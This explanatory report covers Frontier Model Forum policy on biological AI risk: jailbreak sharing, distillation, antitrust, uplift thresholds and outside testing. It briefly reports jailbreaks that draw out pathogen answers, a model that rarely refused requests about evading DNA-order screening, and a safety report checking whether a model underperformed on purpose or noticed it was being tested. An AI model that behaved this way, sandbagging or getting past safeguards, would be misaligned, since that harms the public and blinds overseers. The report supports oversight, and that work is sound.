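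The Forum replies that publication is irreversible. A company can fix a vulnerability later, but it can't take back a dangerous answer or a method for eliciting one. An enhancement that helps a tester find a model's full ability may also help an attacker do so. The Forum argues that outsiders can still check the work if a few of them see the sensitive parts in confidence.

This can work well. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological filters and supplied a version of the model without trained refusals. SecureBio chose its own methods and published its findings, some of them unflattering. After the model's limited release in June 2026, its safeguards refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refused more than 90%. Anthropic likewise gave private material to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a review of a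 different risk, the automation of research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* publicly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

But the companies decide whether to grant this access, and on what terms. SecureBio had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, for only about a week in April 2026. The outside reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check its chemical and biological conclusions for Mythos 5.1, though it had done so for other risks.

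The argument that publishing details would be hazardous is convincing for vulnerabilities, dangerous questions and detailed attack scenarios, but much weaker for the number of test runs, the margin of error, the experts' scores or the result that would have changed the company's mind. Enhancements fall in between, and an independent reviewer's public statement would be a reasonable substitute for their details. The Forum could require such a statement without exposing anything hazardous. It promised in 2025 to review the guidelines regularly, but its list of publications through July 2026 contains no revised version.

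## 2025 to 2026: confidential information sharing among the member companies

The brief's reporting tiers left a model's worst weaknesses to private exchanges between the few people who could act on them. On 28 March 2025, ten days after the brief, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement that lets its members privately tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities that are unique to frontier AI. All six members had signed it, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

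The agreement is voluntary, so a company that finds a dangerous flaw doesn't have to tell the others. But the companies have a good reason to share information, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on the others, and an attacker can try another chatbot if one refuses.

### What the agreement covers

The Forum gives few biological examples, so the ones below are invented.

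| Category | What it covers | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways of defeating a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks, or of corrupting the data it learns from | A company finds a jailbreak that gets its model to answer questions about pathogens that it should refuse |
| Threats | Attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and the people behind them | A group opens accounts at several companies to try out jailbreaks on biological topics |
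| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Tests show that a new model helps novices with laboratory work far more than the last one did |

The definition of a threat centres on attacks against the model. A customer who asks alarming questions about pathogens without trying to bypass safeguards may fall outside it, though that customer could pose just as much biological risk. The Forum has not explained how members handle such cases.

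In a May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum explained why it keeps the scope of information sharing narrow. The Forum argues that a short list of serious risks brings together the teams who build the fixes and spares them many minor reports. The brief also lists nine permitted uses for what a company receives, including better safeguards, evaluations, monitoring and safety research. One permitted use is creating fine-tuning data that closes a known safety gap. A company that received a rival's collection of hazardous biology questions could therefore train its model to refuse them, but not to answer them better. The Forum does not describe how anyone would detect a breach of these limits.

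The Forum spent about a year preparing the agreement with the companies' experts and lawyers. During that time it tried simpler briefings, alerting researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Because this material was already public, the trials tested whether warnings reached the right people, but not whether competitors could keep each other's information confidential.

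The Forum built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure for sharing confidential material. The infrastructure has to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property, since a detailed report of a flaw can reveal how a company's model or filters work. The Forum has published almost nothing about how the infrastructure meets either requirement.

### Why competitors need legal cover

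The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Weighed this way, a warning about a biological jailbreak would very probably be legal. A pact to hold back new models until everyone had fixed the problem would be much riskier, because it would restrict what the companies sell.

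Uncertainty about antitrust law can stop even harmless cooperation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a mid-2026 analysis from Just Security, describes company lawyers who can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms. Getting an advance opinion from the authorities often takes months, which is too slow to help much when someone has just found a serious flaw. A supportive statement from federal agencies would not protect a company from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

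The legal position also became less clear shortly before the Forum's members signed. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by mid-2026 they had issued no guidance on AI security. Felstead suggests that similar worries may have shaped a joint exercise in 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated only models they had already released.

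Companies that share information about ordinary cyberattacks have firmer protection. They once feared antitrust liability too, and Congress responded in 2015 with an explicit exemption. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers certain AI research, while Just Security's analysis treats the new risks as outside it. Congress has been renewing the exemption for short periods. In February 2026 it extended the law only until the end of September, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

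Antitrust law is therefore a real reason for the Forum's caution, but also a convenient one, because companies may have commercial reasons to withhold a finding and outsiders can't tell which reason applied. Just Security's analysis calls antitrust fears a central obstacle but says competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

### What the companies say they have shared

The Forum first reported results on 16 February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and had used them to make their models safer. A collection of jailbreaks is useful because a company can run the whole set against a new model before release. The Forum says members also shared information on capabilities of concern, the category closest to biological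 risk, but it gives no example.

The update mentions one piece of work on biology. The Forum used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The resources include documents on good practice for answering these prompts and datasets for testing models' answers. As of February 2026, the Forum had not published this material, but it aimed to say more about it later that year.

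This may be the most valuable thing the channel has produced for biology. Almost any company can train a model to refuse an openly malicious request, but many requests are ambiguous, and two careful companies may disagree about which ones to refuse. An attacker would go to the more permissive company, and so would a vaccine researcher frustrated by refusals, which gives companies a commercial reason to be lenient. A shared set of hard cases would at least show companies where they differ.

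The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The February update established that members were using the agreement, but it did not give the number of reports, the share that concerned biology, or any case in which a warning from one company led another to fix something. It also did not mention any outside review. The public cannot tell whether one company supplies most of the information while the other five mainly receive it.

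Little of this needs to be secret. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category and the typical time to a fix without helping an attacker, and an independent reviewer could examine a few cases in confidence. The Forum's claim of "concrete safety and security improvements", repeated in the May brief, is believable because companies want to know about jailbreaks that work on their own models. But outsiders can't tell whether the improvements were large or whether any made biological misuse harder.

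### Who else may take part

In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Just Security noted in an analysis later that summer that the Forum had no startups or smaller developers among its members. The news list on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page ends with the May brief and includes no announcement of a new participant.

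Governments have no announced access to the channel either, although the Forum's founding mandate was to build ways of sharing information with them as well as among companies. The May brief mentions only exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". Companies do share information with officials individually. Meserole told the House subcommittee in June that many frontier developers had voluntary arrangements with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Meserole also wanted agencies to clarify when they might have to publish information that companies had shared voluntarily. A company that fears disclosure will be more guarded with an agency than with five rivals bound to secrecy.

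The May brief distinguishes the Forum's *information sharing* from *incident reporting* and *incident response*, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, mostly about what might go wrong, and can run in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering.

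Suppose a company discovers that someone has used a jailbreak to get detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. Incident response means blocking the account and repairing the safeguard. Incident reporting means notifying a regulator, if the event meets the legal definition. Information sharing means warning the other five companies about the jailbreak, which the company could have done weeks earlier, when its own testers first found the technique.

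The Forum worries that badly designed reporting laws would discourage sharing. If warning a competitor could create a duty to notify a regulator, companies' lawyers would advise them to send fewer warnings. The Forum also wants the laws to define incidents precisely and set deadlines that leave time to find the cause. In slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST two days after the brief, the Forum said it was not involved in mandatory reporting.

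These are sensible points about design, though they also suit the companies, which would have less to report under a narrow definition. The difficulty is greater in biology, where almost everything worth knowing, such as a jailbreak, a troubling test result or a suspicious account, comes before anyone gets hurt. The brief recommends voluntary channels for these near misses and early warning signs. If companies report them all through a channel that excludes governments, officials will learn of them only when a company decides to brief them separately. The brief encourages such briefings but leaves them to mutual agreement.

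### A public rating scale for cyber jailbreaks

In late 2026 the Forum published a closely related framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. It addresses the problem that two organisations may judge the same jailbreak differently and fix a minor one first. The framework combines scores for how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easily someone can use it, and how easily someone can find it. The Forum called this version preliminary, said it would test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and invited public comments until 21 December.

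The four scores closely match those in a draft that Anthropic had published in July, although the Forum did not say in its release that its framework came from there. Anthropic adds up the scores to place a jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4, and assessors may then raise the level but not lower it. As in studies of uplift, the result depends on the baseline of what people can already do without the model. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can find Log4Shell.

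The Forum mentions no biological version of the scale in its release, and the next steps it describes belong to its cyber and security workstreams. The member companies may share a biological scale through the confidential channel, perhaps alongside the material on dual-use prompts.

Most of the four scores would also apply to biology. The first would be the hardest to assign. A security researcher can test whether an attack works by running it on an isolated computer, but nobody can responsibly test a model's advice on making a dangerous pathogen, so assessors would have to rely more on expert judgement. They also couldn't publish worked examples as freely as Anthropic did with an old software flaw. But they could publish the scoring rules for biologists outside the companies to criticise, since a rule that a jailbreak is worse if it helps novices with many stages of an attack contains nothing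 an attacker could use.

### The channel and the copying of models

The best-documented case of members sharing information through the Forum concerns competitors who copy their models. These competitors use *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about firms that distil another company's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

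In April, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. It isn't clear whether the companies shared this information under the 2025 agreement. The agreement's category of threats could cover fraudulent accounts, since they are a form of unauthorised access, but the Forum's announcement, update and brief don't mention distillation.

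The safety argument is that distillation can copy a model's abilities but not the filters and account monitoring that the original company runs around it. If the copier then releases its model for anyone to download, nobody can monitor its use, and users can cheaply train away whatever refusals it has. Anthropic named bioweapons among the dangers. Meserole told the House subcommittee that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and that he thought the spread of distillation was related (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He inferred the link from two trends that moved together, and Chinese developers' own research could explain some of the change.

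For biology, the argument is plausible but indirect. If the original model's filters work, a copier can't collect its most hazardous answers, because the model never gives them. The copier can still copy general reasoning skill, which might make its own model better at using biological knowledge from public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that targeted reasoning and began in early July, about three months after Bloomberg's story.

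The copying has a clear commercial motive. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that it was meant to train models that would compete directly with the American companies' products. US officials estimate that it costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning that named six Chinese companies. Its summary focuses on proprietary capabilities, faster development and lower costs.

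The safety argument can still be true, since the same fraudulent account can threaten both revenue and public safety, but this does raise a question about priorities. In the written testimony, Meserole asked for clearer rules on what companies may share, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable". He made no similar request about biology, partly because the hearing was about cybersecurity. The public naturally knows more about distillation, because the companies wanted to publicise it, whereas a biological case might be an information hazard. Still, distillation is the only subject on which outsiders know that members have used the Forum to warn each other, and it is the one with the most money at stake.

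Antitrust law seems to have limited the cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, citing Bloomberg's reporting, says the companies were unsure what they could legally share. Meserole testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not comment on the case but called information sharing in AI "something that we monitor".

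A bill introduced in both houses of Congress on 23 July would loosen these limits. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about copying, biological risk and certain other dangers. They could also agree to delay a model's release if they first told the Justice Department in writing, though the public would not see the notice. Google supports the bill, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, one of its sponsors. Just Security's analysis, written by people who had advised the sponsors on the bill, also supports it.

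The bill would not protect price fixing or dividing up a market, and it would require a company to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. This would usually be easy to prove if the company had shared a biological jailbreak, but harder if it had shared a list of a competitor's accounts, because blocking those accounts protects the company's profits whatever its reasons.

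## May 2025: a common threshold for biological risk

Members of the Frontier Model Forum write thresholds into their frontier AI frameworks to settle before a release which test results should change their plans. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief the Forum published on 12 May 2025, compares the biological thresholds of all six members and finds that they are slight variations on one idea, *non-expert uplift*. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

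The Forum called this an "emerging consensus". After discussions with experts from universities, industry and government, it pointed out what the six companies' existing published frameworks had in common, rather than negotiating a common text.

### Four kinds of threshold

A *compute threshold* is a set amount of computing power used to train a model. Companies can easily measure computing power, but it is a poor guide to biological risk. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it, and a very large model may have no dangerous skills. In its general February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum recommended compute thresholds only as a first filter to identify models that may need a closer look.

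A *risk threshold* is a limit on the harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators set such limits, for example on the chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight, because they have good data on how aircraft fail. AI companies have almost no comparable data. Suppose an analyst thinks a model could contribute to an attack that kills a million people. If the chance of that attack is one in a million per year, the model's expected harm is one death a year, and if the chance is one in a thousand, it is a thousand deaths a year. The analyst may have no good way to choose between these estimates, and so no way to tell whether the model exceeds a limit of 100 expected deaths a year. Someone would also have to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable, which the Forum thought called for a much wider discussion.

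A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, such as designing a dangerous organism without human help. Testing for a capability is easier than estimating a risk, and capabilities indicate danger more directly than computing power does. But a capability threshold leaves out context, such as who will have access to the model.

An *outcome-based threshold* is defined by the harm a model could help cause. The company describes an attack by a particular kind of person, then tests how much the model would help that person carry it out. Meta built its framework this way. The method keeps attention on real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to define and test, and an attacker may choose one that nobody thought of.

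Most companies chose capability thresholds as a compromise between what they could measure and what they cared about. In practice, these are not clearly distinct from outcome-based thresholds, because non-expert uplift involves both the model's ability and a result for the attacker.

### What the six companies had written

The table shows each company's May 2025 threshold for less skilled or less well-equipped attackers, with the level's name in brackets where the brief gives one.

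| Company | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" from expert-level, interactive instruction | Other public research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic science or engineering background, some funding and up to a year | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
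| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability | No generative AI | Cause a mass casualty event |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed | Public research or tools now available | Carry out complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft (Critical) | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | None in the definition | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
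| OpenAI (High) | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |

(Google's baseline comes from a footnote in a model card that it published in August 2025, since the definition in the brief had none.)

All six companies are concerned about people who could not carry out an attack with what they already have, and want to know what the model adds. None of their definitions depends on computing power or treats a model as dangerous merely because it contains hazardous information.

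The companies agreed less about who these people are. Google defined them by their resources and did not mention skill, so a poor biologist with a doctorate might fit its definition better than a rich amateur. Anthropic assumed that the attackers had money and a year available. Microsoft put low-skilled attackers at its highest level, Critical, and people with a STEM education one level down, at High, so the novice in OpenAI's definition is probably closer to High than to Critical.

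Amazon's threshold required a model to help both produce and deploy a weapon, while Anthropic's required help with only one of these. Suppose a model reliably helps a science graduate make a known biological agent but is no use for deploying it. The model would probably cross Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's, but not Amazon's. Google's experts would have to judge whether it substantially increased the graduate's ability to kill many people.

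The biggest gap in the companies' definitions is how much help a model must give to meet the threshold. The companies wrote "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without giving a number. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that each company therefore has to use its own judgement, which makes their results harder to compare, and suggested that agreeing on a meaning for "significant" might be useful. The Forum lists no later brief on biological thresholds among its publications through July 2026.

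### How the baseline changes the result

Suppose researchers give novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step of an attack, and 5% succeed with the tools of 2021, 10% with today's internet, and 15% with the model. OpenAI, with its 2021 baseline, would find that the model triples the success rate. A company that compares the model with what is available now, as Amazon and Meta did, would find a 1.5-fold increase. If both companies had privately decided that a doubling was significant, only OpenAI would treat the model as over the threshold.

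The gap can widen with time. Suppose that two years later 20% of novices succeed with the internet and 25% with a newer model. The uplift has then grown from threefold to fivefold measured against 2021, but shrunk to 1.25-fold measured against the current internet. By the current baseline, the newer model looks safer than the old one even though more novices succeed with it. The Forum saw this as the main argument for a fixed year, because a moving baseline can hide a growing danger that society may need to respond to.

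A baseline fixed to one year has the opposite fault. In the same hypothetical future, a weak model that gives novices no more help than the internet would leave them at 20%, still four times the 2021 figure. Restricting that model would protect almost nobody, because an attacker could do just as well with a search engine. The Forum thought a fixed baseline might be too inflexible in the long run, and left the choice open.

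Researchers also cannot test a control group with the internet as it was in 2021. They can forbid participants to use chatbots, but websites and search engines have also changed since then, so any figure for a past year is partly a guess.

A moving baseline may also include rival companies' models. If every company compares its new model with the best one already on the market, each release may seem to add little while the total help available to a novice keeps growing. Google's baseline avoids this problem by excluding generative AI. But under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may consider rivals' models when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold. If another public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but every company can make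 it at the same time.

### What evidence should count

The Forum recommended that companies draw on several kinds of evidence, because a single test will rarely show that a model has crossed the threshold. It suggested checking whether the model does any of five things significantly better than the baseline resources:

- generating or judging ideas for a biological threat through expert-level scientific reasoning
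- helping someone acquire materials and equipment
- helping with design and formulation, including troubleshooting
- helping with release
- carrying out biological research by itself

The Forum recommended benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks for testing the model's knowledge and its independent work. Expert red-teamers are better placed to judge its ideas, and uplift studies suit troubleshooting because they test whether a person without training gets further with the model's help. The Forum did not say how many of the five abilities a model must have to reach the threshold, or how good it must be at each, because it thought the field was too new for anyone to know.

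Some items on this list don't fit the threshold well. Expert-level reasoning mainly helps people who can recognise a good hypothesis, and a novice would probably gain more from patient help with a failed experiment. It is less clear whether independent research fits, since a novice might not need to learn the work if an agent can do it.

OpenAI now tests several of these abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics and closely matches the Forum's example of predicting unpublished experiments. Another test, which uses harmless organisms, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete alone. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological tests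 of a model for life-science research. Four concern laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and the other four are prediction problems closer to an expert's work.

Most of this evidence is better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but a high score does not show that a novice could use the answers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) calls the knowledge in its multiple-choice tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for harm. OpenAI also uses some tests only to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

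This worked well while models were failing the tests. Once models began to pass them, companies could neither rule out that a model had crossed the threshold nor show that it had. How a company handles this uncertainty may matter more than the exact wording of its threshold.

### What a crossing leads to

The Forum recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when to carry out further assessments or add safeguards, and crossing it does not mean that the company must stop. The Forum's reason was that information alone may not get an attacker into a laboratory or past the controls on dangerous materials.

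Crossing a threshold can still delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum said in a June 2025 technical report that companies may pause deployment or further development at a threshold until their protections are sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the Critical level it also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A company therefore has to interpret vague wording to decide both whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether it is safe enough to sell.

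### Models at or near the threshold

At least three members have treated a model as at or near a biological threshold since the brief came out.

Anthropic did so ten days later, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its "ASL-3" protections, a package of filters, access controls and security measures. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was over the CBRN-3 threshold, though it had not concluded that it was. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had run more than ten evaluations, including expert red teaming, long virology tasks and a trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

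OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that OpenAI would treat the launch as High in the biological and chemical domain and activate the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the general rule that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

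OpenAI has since often rated its models High, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models received the same rating in November, although OpenAI rated them Critical for cybersecurity. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that outside testers found the larger model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

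On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer. Google judged that in some scenarios the model had enough knowledge to set off an early warning, which the company places below the threshold itself. Google could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it added safeguards and kept studying the model.

By November, Google had concluded that Deep Think was below the threshold, which it had reworded in September. A model met the old definition if it could help a low-resourced actor enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Under the new one, the help must produce additional expected harm on a severe scale in Google's reference attack scenarios. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

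Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro under the new definition, and the model did not set off the early warning. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model did notably better than Deep Think on part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, and about as well on virology troubleshooting. Gemini 3 Pro therefore ended up further from the threshold than Deep Think, even though it was at least as good on these two tests.

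Google may have become less cautious by changing its definition of the threshold, but it also had better evidence by then. Its red team found that the new model mostly saved people time. Outside testers found that it could save time for technically trained users, but was of little use to less trained ones and sometimes made them do worse. Google also considered preliminary results from the laboratory trial that the Forum had co-funded. These findings are better evidence about novices than a benchmark result, and Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. But it changed both the definition and the evidence it relied on within a few months. It had also withheld the details of its threat models for Deep Think to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

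In April 2026 Google added a "tracked" level below the threshold, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments against the two levels, and a section on whether the model underperformed on purpose or noticed that it was being tested.

### How the definitions have moved apart

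OpenAI has barely changed its definition. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* still refers to novices, known threats and the 2021 baseline, and only renames the level from High to Tier 2.

Anthropic's definition has changed more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since 8 July, the lower threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons. To meet it, a model must significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons *and* deploy them, and the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The definition no longer includes a 2023 baseline. Read strictly, it is narrower than the May 2025 version, because help with making a weapon would no longer be enough.

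Anthropic also dropped its broader commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that if a careful company pauses by itself, careless ones may take the lead. Biology is partly an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds regardless of what competitors do.

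The three companies still share the idea the Forum identified, but two have moved away from their 2025 definitions in different directions. Anthropic still describes an ability, while Google now estimates harm, which brings it closer to the risk thresholds the Forum considered too hard to use.

The Forum found full agreement only on low-skilled attackers, and the differences are greater one level up. Anthropic and OpenAI already apply safeguards on the assumption that their models may help novices, so the more pressing decision for them is now about experts and new kinds of threat. OpenAI's highest level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish through connected equipment without human intervention.

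Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold was substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Since then, a model has crossed the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists and create a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to make the threshold match the threat of concern more closely. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the new threshold.

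Google has no separate biological level for experts. Its threshold covers attackers with low to medium resources, and the level it added in 2026 is below that threshold. If all three companies built the same model, they could therefore disagree about how well it helped experts and whether their frameworks required them to assess this.

### Who decides that a model has crossed

Each company judges its own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Google refers to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that generally welcomes the 2026 changes, objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with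 limited external accountability.

The objection is serious because if the company finds that a model has crossed the threshold, it has to pay for safeguards, refuse some legitimate customers and perhaps postpone a release. It also chooses the baseline and the tests, decides what "significant" means, and can rewrite the threshold afterwards. Outside testing helps less than it might because, as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio points out in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, companies often set the scope of these tests themselves and no rule requires them to act on the results.

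The companies can reply that judgement is needed because no agreed combination of tests shows that a model has crossed the threshold. They can also argue that they know their models best and that a fixed pass mark might soon be out of date. OpenAI describes its decisions as a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including tests by third parties. The record supports the companies to some extent, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added safeguards before they had shown that the safeguards were needed, which a company determined to avoid the threshold would not have done.

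Outsiders also have some influence. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, although the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests even without the filters. SecureBio's finding led OpenAI to correct a safeguard, but OpenAI still decided for itself which level the model had reached.

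The companies' caution is good evidence that they take the thresholds seriously, but it hasn't been tested very hard. None of the crossings described here kept a model off the market, because each company could accept that its model might be dangerous and still release it with protections. A harder case would be a valuable model that crossed the threshold and couldn't be adequately protected. A company can also reclassify a model as below the threshold on its own authority, as Google did with Deep Think.

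Anthropic concedes much of the objection. It says in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its own rules don't yet go that far. Anthropic must get an outside review when a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the company has cut important safety information from the public report. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger that requirement, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, can ask for a review.

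## 2023 to 2026: the research the Forum funded and what it found

A model crosses the members' common threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific training, but in May 2025 hardly anyone had measured that help in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the few hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. The Forum helped fund two benchmarks and then these researchers' much larger trial. Models appeared to outperform experts on the benchmarks, but novices with models did about as badly in the trial as novices without them. Too few participants succeeded to make that comparison precise.

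### The AI Safety Fund

Most of the Forum's research money has gone through the AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies launched the fund on 25 October 2023 in the Forum's announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The other donors are Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philanthropic organisations Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum does not say in its annual report how much each of them gave.

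The fund's exact size is unclear. The companies promised more than $10 million at the launch, and the Forum's current page, *AI Safety Fund*, still lists "$10 million+", but the Forum's annual report calls it a $12 million initiative. The two rounds of grants so far total about $9.2 million, so roughly $1 million to $3 million may remain, before running costs.

The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, ran the fund at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, the first round of money went to "solicited grantees", researchers whom the fund had approached, rather than to winners of an open competition. They could study only models that companies had already deployed. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety evaluations, other dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour by models. The Forum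 has not named all twelve in its annual report, but two must have been SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, an American research company, because both had finished their benchmarks months before the second round of awards.

Meridian opened the second round to everyone in November 2024. The AI Safety Fund's call for biology proposals, *RFP* (2024), offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It invited studies of whether models could help someone hide a weapons project from oversight and whether they made biological tools more dangerous. It also invited safeguard research on removing hazardous knowledge from models and on keeping protections in place when someone modifies a downloaded model.

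Applications closed in January 2025. In June Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum awarded a little over $5.2 million to 11 recipients that November, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Three of the projects in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are about biological threats or close to it:

- The California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect proteins that mimic dangerous ones.
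- Faculty AI, a British company, is automating red teaming for biosecurity.
- SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

A fourth grant, to FutureHouse for benchmarks of AI-driven experimental design, may also involve biology. The rest went to cybersecurity, agent monitoring and similar topics. The Forum didn't disclose the amounts of individual grants, so outsiders can't work out biology's share of the funding.

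### The Virology Capabilities Test

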